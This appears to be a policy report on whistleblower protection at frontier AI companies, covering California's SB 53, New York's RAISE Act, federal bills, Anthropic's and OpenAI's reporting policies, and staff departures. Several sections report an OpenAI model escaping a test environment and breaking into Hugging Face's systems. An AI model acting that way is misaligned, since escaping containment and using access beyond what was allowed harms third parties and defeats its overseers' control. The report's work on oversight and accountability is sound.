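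A colleague on the same team worries that the model's confident but wrong medical advice may kill several people over the next year. The framework doesn't mention medical advice, and the colleague knows of no law the company has broken. SB 53 would not protect the colleague for reporting this, because the deaths would be too few and too scattered, and giving bad advice is not one of the model behaviors the Act lists. The Act would protect the colleague for reporting a risk that the model could help a novice make a nerve agent and kill hundreds, if the colleague had good reason to fear it.

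The third worker tests the same model as a freelance contractor. The Labor Code provisions protect employees, so the contractor has no clear protection even for reporting the breach of the framework. LawAI thinks that contractors who work full-time for one company over a long period could argue in court that they are employees. Greenberg Traurig advises AI developers to check their contractors' practices too, since California defines "employee" broadly.

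| Worker | Company breaks its framework | Catastrophic danger, no law broken | Smaller danger, no law broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator on the risk team | Yes, under SB 53 and section 1102.5 | Yes, under SB 53 | No |
| Engineer with no risk duties | Yes, under section 1102.5 | No | No |
| Contractor | Only if a court treats them as an employee | Only if a court treats them as a covered employee | No |

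Like contractors, outside evaluation firms lack whistleblower protection under SB 53. Legislators removed it at the last minute, according to Ganz and Koch in *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI*. A non-disclosure agreement can therefore stop an evaluation firm from taking its concerns to the developer's board or a regulator.

The evaluator's protection depends on how the company wrote its framework. If the framework requires staff to repeat inconclusive tests, the evaluator can report that a test wasn't repeated. If it only promises that leaders will weigh all relevant evidence, the evaluator would probably have to prove a catastrophic danger instead. A large developer must also publish summaries of its risk assessments when it releases a new model, and the Act prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. An employee could therefore report a summary that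 listed the risk as low when staff had found the result unclear, although the Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

### The case for a narrower law

Earlier drafts of SB 53 protected contractors, board members and all employees. According to San Francisco Public Press, amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025 narrowed these protections, although an expert group convened by the governor had recommended covering contractors and third parties.

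Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, an advocacy group that co-sponsored the bill, defended the narrower version to the newspaper. Gandhi argued that if too many people had these protections, more would use them unfairly, and that companies had a legitimate interest in their trade secrets. LawAI also sees an advantage in limiting who can report catastrophic risks, because the people responsible for handling them are probably the best informed and should therefore make better reports.

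The Act protects disclosures to officials and to people inside the company, not to the press or competitors, and it exempts workers' reports from California's public records law. The argument about trade secrets is therefore weaker than the concern about the number of reports, since officials must be able to tell good reports from bad ones. Ganz and Koch cite a survey of staff at leading AI companies in which no respondent was confident that the government would understand their concerns and act on them. They also report that the attorney general's office was hiring an AI expert.

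Legislators also had a political reason for restraint, because the governor had vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, in 2024. A California State Assembly analysis describes SB 53 as "much narrower than its predecessor" and as a light-touch measure based on transparency.

### Pay and independence

SB 53 has no rule on how companies pay their risk staff, so a company could tie an assessor's whole bonus to the launch date without violating the statute.

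The Act has little on independence either. A large developer's framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects, including its "internal governance practices" for carrying out the framework and its review of risk assessments before deployment. The developer chooses the practices, so it could have the head of product review the assessments, as long as it described this accurately. The Act does not require a separate risk executive, adequate resources for assessors or a staff survey, all of which appear in some form in the EU Code.

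However, the description is binding. If a company writes that a risk officer outside the product team must approve every release, it can face a penalty of up to $1 million for ignoring that rule, and its employees can report the violation. This binding effect could give some of the EU Code's softer promises legal force in California, if a company includes them in the framework it publishes there. It also gives companies a reason to promise less. They can weaken a framework at any time by publishing the new version and a justification within 30 days.

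### Which companies SB 53 covers, and enforcement so far

The Act does not require the state to publish a list of covered companies, and the computing power used to train a model is often secret. As of 26 January 2026, LawAI counted only OpenAI and xAI as publicly known frontier developers, and only OpenAI as a large one. Three days later, *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for staff at AI companies, named OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI among the developers governed by Californian and EU rules. The two sources may differ because of what each was willing to infer about unpublished training runs. LawAI's count is also nearly a year old, and developers have trained new models since.

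The choice of companies was still open in November, when *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) listed it among the decisions California faces in implementing the Act. The state's Department of Technology must recommend any changes to the Act's definitions by 1 January 2027.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has taken action against OpenAI over safety rather than its treatment of workers. In late September 2026 his office subpoenaed the company while investigating an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). On 15 November Bonta sued OpenAI, alleging that it misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate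 safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

That summary does not mention SB 53. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the Act did not cover the OpenAI hack and that its sponsor, state senator Scott Wiener, considers this a mistake. Under the Act, companies would usually not have to report a break-in that injures nobody and causes less than $1 billion in damage.

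No retaliation case under the new Labor Code sections appears to have become public by early December 2026. From 1 January 2027, the attorney general must publish a yearly report with anonymised information about the workers' reports the office has reviewed. These yearly reports should give a first idea of whether anyone is using the law, though a low number would be as hard to interpret as a company's empty log of concerns.

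### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Kodama and Chen describe it as similar to SB 53, but requiring more detailed frameworks and setting a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents instead of 15 days. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also lists Illinois among the states that have enacted such laws.

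The RAISE Act relies on New York's existing whistleblower law to protect workers, according to San Francisco Public Press. That law protects people who reasonably believe they are reporting "a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". LawAI notes that the law covers contractors and significant harm to even one person. The colleague who worried about medical advice and the freelance tester would therefore both have a much better claim in New York than in California.

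### Proposals in Congress

No federal law gives workers at private AI companies similar protection. The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would provide it. The bill had support from both parties, but Legisletter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, shows no action after the bill was referred to a Senate committee on 15 May 2025.

The bill would protect reports of a "substantial and specific" danger to public health, public safety or national security, with no minimum number of deaths. The National Whistleblower Center's *AIWPA Statement* (2025) explains that workers could report inside the company, to regulators or to Congress. A worker who suffered retaliation would first complain to the Department of Labor and could file a complaint directly after 180 days. Companies could not use agreements signed in advance to force these disputes into arbitration.

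In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical terms as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, say the amendment adds contractors, although Luskin reads the original bill as already covering them. Neither the bill nor the amendment had become law when Sayidali, Ganz and Koch wrote in August. They illustrate the need for such a law with the Hugging Face incident, saying it is unclear whether current law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had warned a government body about the danger beforehand.

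Congress could also remove protection. A bipartisan House draft would override state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). SB 53 does not apply where it conflicts with federal law. California's general whistleblower law is not specific to AI and might survive, but an evaluator could no longer use it to report a breach of any part of SB 53 that had been overridden.

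### Silencing agreements and SEC Rule 21F-17

A worker who has signed a broad non-disclosure agreement may stay silent even if no court would enforce it. Sayidali and colleagues cite a finding by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, that such agreements deter reports because employees don't know the agreements are unenforceable. The federal bills would let a whistleblower defeat such an agreement afterwards, but would not punish a company for writing one.

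The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, already prohibits imposing agreements that impede people from reporting to it, even if an agreement never stops anyone from reporting. The SEC brought a record number of cases under this rule, Rule 21F-17, in the 2024 fiscal year, one of which ended in an $18 million penalty.

The rule concerns possible violations of securities law, so it is of limited use to AI risk staff. It might help the evaluator if the company had told investors that it always followed its safety framework, but it would not help the colleague whose fear involved no violation.

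Like the SEC rule, SB 53 prohibits developers from even entering into a contract that prevents covered employees from making protected reports. But it has no comparable penalty, and it doesn't mention the shares that make up much of many employees' pay. Sayidali and colleagues find the federal bills unclear on whether taking back an employee's shares would count as retaliation, and they recommend adding a sentence saying that it does.

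## How staff at Anthropic and OpenAI can report a concern

SB 53 requires large developers to have an anonymous reporting channel but lets them design it, so each company's policy determines who reads a report first, who investigates it and how long the person who made it waits for an answer. By January 2026, only two of the leading developers had published such a policy. OpenAI published one in October 2024 and replaced it with a longer one on 12 January 2026. Anthropic's policy, published in December 2025, is narrower and covers breaches of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP).

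### One report at Anthropic

Suppose the employee with the Tuesday deadline works at Anthropic and learns that a manager has left the unclear test result out of the risk assessment. Anthropic's Transparency Hub, a web page on its safety practices updated in July 2026, lists three internal channels for safety concerns. Staff can report incidents of harmful use through an emergency system, suggest safety improvements in a general forum, and anonymously report possible violations of the company's RSP commitments through a third channel.

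The employee could talk to the manager or post in the forum, which may be the quickest remedy if the omission was an honest mistake. But a suggestion in a forum is not a report of noncompliance. To make one, the employee has to claim that the company has broken the RSP, which here means arguing that the RSP required the company to take account of the result. Arguing only that the model may be more dangerous than colleagues think would not be enough.

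According to AIWI's *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025), an anonymous report goes through NAVEX, an outside reporting tool, to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, who at the time was Jared Kaplan, one of the company's founders. A report about the officer's behaviour goes to Anthropic's president instead. This keeps the report away from the person it accuses, but both recipients belong to top management. Neither would be neutral if they had agreed with each other to leave the result out.

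Anthropic said in its survey response for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) that its whistleblowing function can investigate senior managers without management's approval and can bring in outside experts. Reports that fall under SB 53 also go to the board each quarter, as the Act requires.

Anthropic also told the institute that its policy sets out penalties for retaliation and a procedure for investigating claims of it. In the December text, the company treats raising a concern internally about RSP noncompliance as legally protected. AIWI wants to know which law Anthropic means.

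Legal protection for Anthropic staff who report a concern may depend on which of the company's two frameworks it involves. Anthropic uses its Frontier Compliance Framework, published in December 2025, to comply with California's SB 53, and describes its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as voluntary. California law protects staff who report a breach of the compliance framework. Breaking a promise that appears only in the RSP may not violate any law, so employees who reported it might have to rely on Anthropic's own promise to protect them.

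The two frameworks also cover different dangers. According to Anthropic, the RSP's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings, and automated research. The compliance framework also covers offensive hacking and harmful manipulation. If an employee believed that colleagues had skipped a hacking test, the relevant commitment would probably be in the compliance framework, but Anthropic's description of the anonymous channel mentions only the RSP.

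What counts as noncompliance also changes when Anthropic rewrites the RSP. It did so in February 2026, two months after publishing the reporting policy, and Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on 8 July. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) criticises version 3.0 for retreating from earlier commitments to pause. An employee who could have reported a missed pause in December 2025 might have had no broken commitment to report by summer 2026.

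AIWI mainly criticizes the December text for covering only part of what a whistleblowing policy should. Other misconduct and lawbreaking fall under separate policies that Anthropic had not published, and AIWI found it confusing how the policies fit together. AIWI was also unsure how far the policy covers outsiders. Anthropic wrote it for employees and board members, but research partners and evaluation firms also seem able to use the channel. Clear coverage would help them because SB 53 does not cover them.

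### The same report at OpenAI

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) might not have counted the employee's objection as a report of misconduct. The policy treated an AI safety concern as misconduct only if someone had broken a law, a regulation or a company policy. Concerns about business decisions, including research plans and product launches, went to the teams responsible for those decisions. An objection to the Tuesday launch could therefore have gone back to the people who had set the date.

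OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) has a separate category for AI safety concerns. This category covers any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society. Examples include noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework (OpenAI's safety framework) and gaps in the launch process. Employees don't have to identify a broken rule, so the category is much wider than the one in Anthropic's published policy.

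OpenAI encourages staff to raise such concerns first in ordinary research and launch discussions. But they can go at any time to the Compliance team or to the Integrity Line, which Compliance manages and which accepts anonymous reports. The next step depends on whether the report alleges misconduct.

If the employee alleges that the manager intentionally broke a safety policy, OpenAI treats the report as one of misconduct:

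1. OpenAI aims to acknowledge the report within two business days.
2. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the case to an investigation team, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security. It may also notify the board's audit committee if the allegations are serious.
3. The investigator gathers documents, interviews the people involved and tries to determine whether anyone broke a law or policy.
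4. The investigator discusses the findings with colleagues who need to know, such as HR, and agrees the outcome and any discipline with the appropriate manager.
5. The employee receives an update within 30 days of the report, unless there are extenuating circumstances.

If the employee reports only that the risk assessment is too optimistic, Compliance reviews the concern with experts on the subject to check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. OpenAI states that this is not a formal investigation. Compliance may decide that the right people are already dealing with the matter, or it may pass the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group (whose advice OpenAI's leadership can override), or the board's Safety and Security Committee. The policy sets no deadline for the review, but Compliance promises to tell the employee when it has finished.

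This review could help if the manager had hidden the unclear result from the people approving the launch, but it would help less if they knew about the result and went ahead anyway. OpenAI asks staff who dislike a decision to consider whether it followed from good intentions, sound reasoning and real debate, because "disagreement alone does not mean something has gone wrong". That is reasonable for most technical disputes, although the decision to launch *Challenger* also followed a debate.

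OpenAI prohibits retaliation, including subtle forms such as deliberately isolating someone who raised a concern. However, its definition of retaliation excludes "honest feedback or performance management", which is how a manager would probably describe a bad review. Employees must also be careful when collecting evidence, because the policy lists taking documents outside OpenAI's IT systems as misconduct unless the law protects doing so. It also lists leaks to the media.

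| Subject | OpenAI's policy, October 2024 | OpenAI's policy, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety concerns | Misconduct if someone broke a law or policy; otherwise usually a business decision | A separate category that does not require a broken rule |
| Coordination | Several functions, with questions going to Legal | Compliance |
| Feedback | Case by case | Deadlines for misconduct reports; notice when a safety review ends |
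| Anonymous reports | Staff may not try to find out who made one | No such ban, but OpenAI states that it cannot use the line's metadata to identify anyone |
| Staff's own inquiries | OpenAI asks staff not to conduct them | No such request |
| Outside authorities | Federal, state and local agencies | Also Congress, with a specific reference to California's attorney general and SB 53 |
| Staff in the EU | No separate terms | An appendix that protects more people and explains when the law may protect going public |

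The change on anonymity is a step back in one respect, because OpenAI's new policy has no general ban on trying to identify a reporter. The contents of a report can identify its author even without metadata. The EU appendix does limit whom OpenAI can tell about a reporter's identity.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) calls the new policy the most comprehensive published by a leading AI company. AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the old policy and found that the new one at least partly addressed eight of them, including three of the five AIWI considered critical. OpenAI said it had begun the revision before receiving them.

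AIWI praises the new deadlines, but they appear in the policy's section on misconduct and don't apply to an employee who believes a risk estimate is too low but can't point to an intentional violation. AIWI also finds it unclear how independent Compliance is from the legal department, HR and executives. The policy offers no appeal and no separate route for reports about senior leaders. It also doesn't mention some of the duties in SB 53, such as the monthly updates and the quarterly reports to directors. OpenAI may perform them anyway, but an employee can't tell from the policy.

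OpenAI's revised policy covers a wider range of concerns than Anthropic's and describes the procedure in more detail. The Information's headline about the revision said that OpenAI had one-upped Anthropic. But Anthropic has committed to checking compliance with its reporting policy through monitoring and internal and external reviews, and OpenAI's policy contains no comparable commitment.

### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

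The Future of Life Institute asked eight AI companies about their whistleblowing policies for its December 2025 index, which used evidence collected up to 8 November. Four answered at least in part. Z.ai, a Chinese developer, returned the survey but skipped the whistleblowing section, and Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud did not return it. The answers below are the companies' own statements, made before Anthropic published its policy and OpenAI revised its policy.

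| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published policy | Yes | No, but expected to share more soon | Code of conduct public, other policies internal | No |
| Concerns covered | Breaches of law or the safety framework, other credible safety concerns, and pressure to lower safety standards | The same, plus misleading statements about AI capabilities | The same as Anthropic | Breaches of law |
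| People protected | Current employees and contractors | Current and former employees, contractors, research partners, suppliers, and people who help whistleblowers | The same as Anthropic | No answer |
| Anonymous reports | Yes, with technical protection, plus confidentiality for named reporters | The same as OpenAI | Yes, with technical protection | Yes, but no technical protection specified |
| Deadlines | None | No answer | Acknowledgement in 7 days, update in 30, outcome in 90, and a right to escalate inside or outside the company after a missed deadline | None |
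| Disclosure outside the company | Broadly protected | Broadly protected | Broadly protected | Protected for reports to a competent authority |
| Contract terms that could deter disclosure | Limit public disclosure only | None | Limit public disclosure only | No answer |

Google DeepMind reported the strongest deadlines, but outsiders could not check this because the company had not published its policy. Such checks matter because a company's answers may not match its policy. OpenAI stated that its policy explicitly covered credible safety concerns even when no specific rule was broken, but the 2024 text listed AI safety only where someone had violated a law or policy.

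OpenAI also chose the option that its policy broadly protects outside disclosure when internal channels fail. The question listed regulators, journalists and civil society groups as examples of recipients. In its note, OpenAI mentioned only government agencies, and its current policy treats unauthorised leaks to the media as misconduct. Outside its EU appendix, the policy describes no circumstances in which it would protect an employee who went to the press.

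OpenAI said that its confidentiality clauses have exceptions for internal reports and reports to regulators, and that it uses non-disparagement clauses, which forbid criticism of the company, only when both sides have agreed to one. OpenAI (2026) confirms that current and former employees still may not reveal trade secrets, except in legally protected disclosures. A safety test result could be a trade secret and also the only good evidence of a danger.

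In the July 2026 edition of the Future of Life Institute's index, OpenAI said that it acknowledges reports within seven days and gives updates within 30. It had also extended protection to research partners, suppliers and people who help whistleblowers. Its list of protected people still did not include former employees, although the EU appendix covers them where EU law requires it. Anthropic's December policy adds public detail about RSP reports, but Anthropic has not published its other policies. xAI did not return the 2026 survey, so its latest answers are from 2025.

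### The campaign for published policies

AIWI launched a campaign in July 2025 to persuade AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and more than 35 people and organisations signed up to it. *AI Companies*, the open call behind the campaign, distinguishes two levels of transparency. The first is publishing the policy itself, including who can use it, who investigates and how appeals work. The second is publishing evidence of how well the system works, such as the number of reports and what happened to the people who made them.

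The argument for the first level, publishing the policy, is that employees need to compare a company's promises with the law before they rely on them, and outside experts can spot gaps that staff would miss. AIWI adds that a description of a reporting procedure contains no trade secrets, which seems right. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that executives fear staff will release secrets and call it whistleblowing. That fear is more reasonable, but publishing the policy would not make such leaks easier.

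One AI company responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that the organisation had offered to help the company before and after the launch. He declined to name the company because AIWI was still trying to work with it. Meta and Alphabet, Google's parent company, did not respond when Transformer asked whether they would publish their policies.

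OpenAI published its first policy after a public dispute over its exit agreements. AIWI credits Anthropic as the first to publish one without pressure from a scandal or a regulator. The absence of regulatory pressure is debatable, because Anthropic published its policy about two weeks before SB 53 took effect.

### What a published policy cannot show

Under OpenAI's policy, Compliance may take a safety concern to the board. Readers cannot tell from the policy whether Compliance has ever done so, how many reports arrive, how many lead to a change in a launch, or how many of the people who made them still work at the company a year later.

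The Future of Life Institute considers Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but undermined by how the company treats critics. Meta is enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of public policy at Facebook who wrote a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling bars her from promoting the book, with a penalty of $50,000 for each breach. That case may influence employees deciding whether to speak up more than the policy does.

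Trust is especially hard to judge from outside. AIWI interviewed current and former staff and contractors at leading AI companies and found that many did not know about or understand their employer's reporting system. One respondent to its anonymous survey felt uncomfortable even asking about the procedures. Another expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation". A former insider said that managers automatically learned when someone attended whistleblowing training. AIWI gives no sample size, and people who distrust their employer may be more willing to talk to a whistleblower organisation, so the accounts show that the problem exists but not how common it is.

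AIWI points out that internal policies create enforceable rights only if they do so explicitly and the employment contract doesn't override them. American technology companies usually employ people at will, so they can dismiss staff without giving a reason. Workers who report only inside the company can also lose some legal protection. In *Digital Realty*, the US Supreme Court held that the anti-retaliation rules in the Dodd-Frank Act, a financial reform law, do not cover people who have not reported to the SEC. AIWI therefore advises staff to consult an independent lawyer before they escalate a serious concern.

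To support its warning, AIWI reports that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had first reported inside their company. But most whistleblowers report internally first, including three-quarters of those who received SEC awards in 2021, and a company can't easily punish someone whose report it doesn't know about. The figure doesn't show how likely an internal report is to lead to retaliation. Calculating that would require the number of people who reported internally and suffered no harm, which companies seldom publish.

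AIWI suggests several useful measures, including the share of reports that are anonymous, the share of reporters who later leave, and how satisfied reporters are with the process. A rising share of anonymous reports could be a sign of falling trust, and a high departure rate among reporters would suggest retaliation even if nobody had filed a complaint. If a company received only a few reports a year, these percentages would vary widely from year to year and might identify people. It could instead publish figures covering several years or let an outside reviewer see the cases.

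AIWI cites a 2020 George Washington University study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 listed American companies. Companies with more reports paid fewer and smaller government fines and faced fewer material lawsuits. This is a correlation, and well-run companies may both receive more reports and have less legal trouble. Still, it gives an AI company little reason to treat a high number of reports as a bad sign.

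The Future of Life Institute's *Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) gave all eight companies zero for staff training and zero for independent certification of their reporting systems. These scores reflect the evidence the institute had, so a company might train its staff well and still score zero. In the 2026 index, all nine companies again scored zero for certification.

AIWI found no major AI company that regularly publishes figures on the use and results of its reporting system. By comparison, 54% of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study released statistics on whistleblowing cases. According to AIWI, Anthropic has come closest among AI developers because it informally shared some information about the use of its channel in a review of the RSP with METR. Its Transparency Hub describes the three channels but gives no figures for any of them.

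## What resignations and dismissals at OpenAI and Anthropic show

Outsiders have no figures from the concern channels, so they learn what worries employees mainly when someone leaves and talks about it. Until May 2024, people who left OpenAI could lose their shares for talking about their worries.

### OpenAI's exit agreements and the right to warn

On 17 May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI was asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or reveal that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused could lose their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that April without signing, expected to give up equity worth about $1.7 million, according to The New York Times.

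OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied the next day that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He also said he had not known about the clause and was embarrassed by it. Vox then published company documents, some with Altman's signature, that gave OpenAI wide powers to take equity back or block its sale. Within about a week, OpenAI dropped the clause and released former employees from the ban on criticism, except where both sides had agreed not to criticize each other.

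Altman may well have been right that nobody had lost any equity. But a threat like this works without being carried out, because few people would risk losing $1.7 million to find out whether the company was serious. The silence of people who left OpenAI before May 2024 is therefore no evidence that they were content.

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike also left that month. They had led the "superalignment" team, which worked on controlling AI systems smarter than people. According to Lawfare, OpenAI had publicly promised the team 20% of its computing power. Leike wrote after resigning that the team had been "struggling for compute" and that safety culture had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune (2024), citing Bloomberg, reported that OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into broader research. Kokotajlo later said that resignations had greatly reduced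 the number of long-term safety researchers at the company, and Fortune (2024) listed eight more who had left by late August.

A Lawfare article argued that the best explanation for the resignations was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously. That is a lot to infer from two departures. Sutskever had largely disappeared from view since the board's failed attempt to remove Altman the previous November, which alone could explain his leaving. Leike's complaint about computing power is stronger evidence, because whether the team got its 20% could be checked against OpenAI's own records.

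On 4 June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Six of them withheld their names. They asked AI companies to make four commitments:

1. Stop using agreements that forbid criticism over risk, and stop punishing critics through their equity.
2. Give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent expert organisation.
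3. Support a culture of open criticism.
4. Do not retaliate against staff who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

OpenAI answered that it valued debate about the technology and already had an anonymous hotline. SB 53 has since given some California employees an anonymous channel whose reports reach the directors, which is part of the second commitment. The fourth commitment is the hardest for a company to accept, because it lets an employee judge whether the other routes have failed.

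### Jacob Coxon and Anthropic

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and explained why in seven posts on X. Coxon had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Coxon wrote that "[n]either company is acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards self-improving superintelligence (quoted in paddo, 2026, *I Agree With Jacob*).

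Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (making AI systems act on the goals people intend), replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Dario Amodei, the chief executive, wrote, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". Amodei then published a plan for developing AI more cautiously, which paddo describes as a plan to keep building. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had already dropped its pledge to pause.

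The agreement was mostly about how dangerous future models may be. Senior people at Anthropic evidently feel free to say alarming things in public on that subject, which counts in the company's favour. This does not show that a junior assessor could do the same about an upcoming launch, or that anyone's objection changes a decision, which is the part of open challenge that costs a company money.

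Coxon built models and was not one of Anthropic's risk staff, so Coxon saw the pace of research up close but probably saw less of how colleagues wrote and approved risk assessments. Joe Benton was better placed to see that, having worked on Anthropic's safety team until late August, when Benton left to join METR, the non-profit evaluator. Benton explained the move three days after Coxon's posts. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition pushes every leading company to invest too little in safety. Benton thinks it is partly luck that Anthropic has had no incident as severe as the one in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If Benton is right about competition, a company with a better culture than its rivals would feel the same pressure.

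### Three dismissals at OpenAI

News that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers came out on 1 October 2026. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak Of Confidential Data* (Kanchwala, 2026) names them as Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information* (Sinkewicz, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal's sources, who said the three had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation.

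OpenAI's public statement was less specific. The company said that an investigation had confirmed that the three mishandled sensitive information outside its procedures, and that this had broken the trust its work depends on. *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 爱范儿, includes the statement and a response by Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July. Achiam did not think safety researchers should be free to disclose any technical secret they liked, but he argued that everything depended on the kind of information involved, and that OpenAI had not made enough public to justify such a damaging step.

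OpenAI has a legitimate interest in confidentiality, partly for safety reasons. A company that cannot control who sees its technical secrets will struggle to protect a dangerous model from theft. If staff share material with outside groups whenever they see fit, the company also has a reason to show its safety researchers less.

Without the facts of the case, though, nobody outside can tell discipline from retaliation. The following would help to decide.

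| Fact to establish | Suggests ordinary discipline | Suggests retaliation |
|---|---|---|
| What they shared | Code, model weights or business plans | Evidence of a danger that OpenAI had kept quiet |
| Who received it | A group with no right to see it | An evaluator already cleared to see similar material |
| Earlier concerns | None | One of them had recently raised a safety problem |
| How the investigation began | A routine security alert | A complaint from someone whose work they had criticised |
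| Other cases | Staff outside the safety team lost their jobs for similar breaches | Others got a warning |
| Permission | They ignored a working approval process | They asked for approval and never got an answer |

Both columns can be true, since an employee may raise a serious concern in July and break a reasonable security rule in August. California's two-stage test for retaliation can handle such mixed cases. It helps someone dismissed only for going to an outside safety group much less, because SB 53 does not protect reports to such groups. The dismissals could therefore be lawful even if the information showed a real danger.

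In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher on its superalignment team, over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that June that the alleged leak was a document of safety ideas, which he had sent to three outside researchers for comment after removing anything sensitive. He also said the company told him he would have received only a warning if he had not earlier sent the board a memo about weak security. OpenAI said that the concerns he raised had not led to his dismissal. An outsider would need the personnel file to settle the matter.

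Lawful dismissals can affect a culture too. *OpenAI Fires Safety Researchers as Confidentiality and AI Oversight Collide* (Abdullahi, 2026) connects the 2026 case with independent testing, which depends on company staff talking to outsiders. A researcher who remains at OpenAI and works with an outside evaluator now has good reason to ask which conversations are safe. The damage may be small if OpenAI has told its staff what the three did wrong. Otherwise, careful people will probably say less than the rules allow.

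### David Robinson's case against OpenAI's culture

The Atlantic published David Robinson's "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken" two days after news of the dismissals. TechCrunch reported no connection between the two events, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

Robinson's old job resembled that of the employee with the Tuesday deadline. He spent three and a half years at OpenAI, where he led transparency work on the safety team, helped draft the Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. His main charge, reported in Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026), is that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care.

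Robinson does not accuse his former colleagues of bad faith. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as writing that they are smart, work hard and try to make good choices. His account is much closer to Vaughan's account of *Challenger*, in which competent people came to accept a growing danger, than to one of staff shading their estimates for a bonus. He also thinks the debate has to go beyond particular rules and new laws. *Співробітник служби безпеки OpenAI звільняється, стверджуючи, що культура компанії «порушена»* (Сизов, 2026) relays TechCrunch's reading that the essay describes habits of Silicon Valley in general. If that is right, other AI companies should expect the same questions.

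Robinson's first specific complaint is about "iterative deployment", OpenAI's method of releasing a system, watching for problems and strengthening the safeguards in response. The argument for it is that real use exposes faults that laboratory tests miss. Robinson objects that it "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable. His objection is sound, because learning from failure is a good method only while the company and everyone else can withstand the worst failure. But his main example fits the objection less well, because the break-in at Hugging Face began in a test environment. A company could slow down every product launch and still have that accident, so his argument has to cover internal research as well as releases.

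The second complaint is that AI companies lack safety expertise. Robinson wants them to run more like nuclear power plants or busy airports, with layers of backup and slow planning, so that one person's mistake can't cause a disaster. "AI companies don't know how – but other people do", he wrote, as quoted in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). An outsider with access to staff records could test part of this by counting how many people in safety posts have worked in nuclear power, aviation or finance, and checking whether any of them can delay a launch. Hiring such people would not fully solve the problem. Nuclear engineers know in some detail how a reactor fails, whereas Robinson himself warns that AI capabilities are advancing faster than the understanding of alignment. Even in an established field, expertise may not be enough, since NASA had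 plenty of aerospace experts when it lost the Challenger shuttle in January 1986.

The third complaint, as summarised in The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), is that the pace leaves too little room for care. Twelve launches in three and a half years is one every three and a half months on average, and more often if Robinson took over the reports partway through. A team on that schedule can improve the next report but will find it much harder to redesign how the company tests models, since a large change could take longer than the gap between launches. OpenAI's records should show how many such changes staff proposed, and how many got a proper decision before everyone became busy with the next launch.

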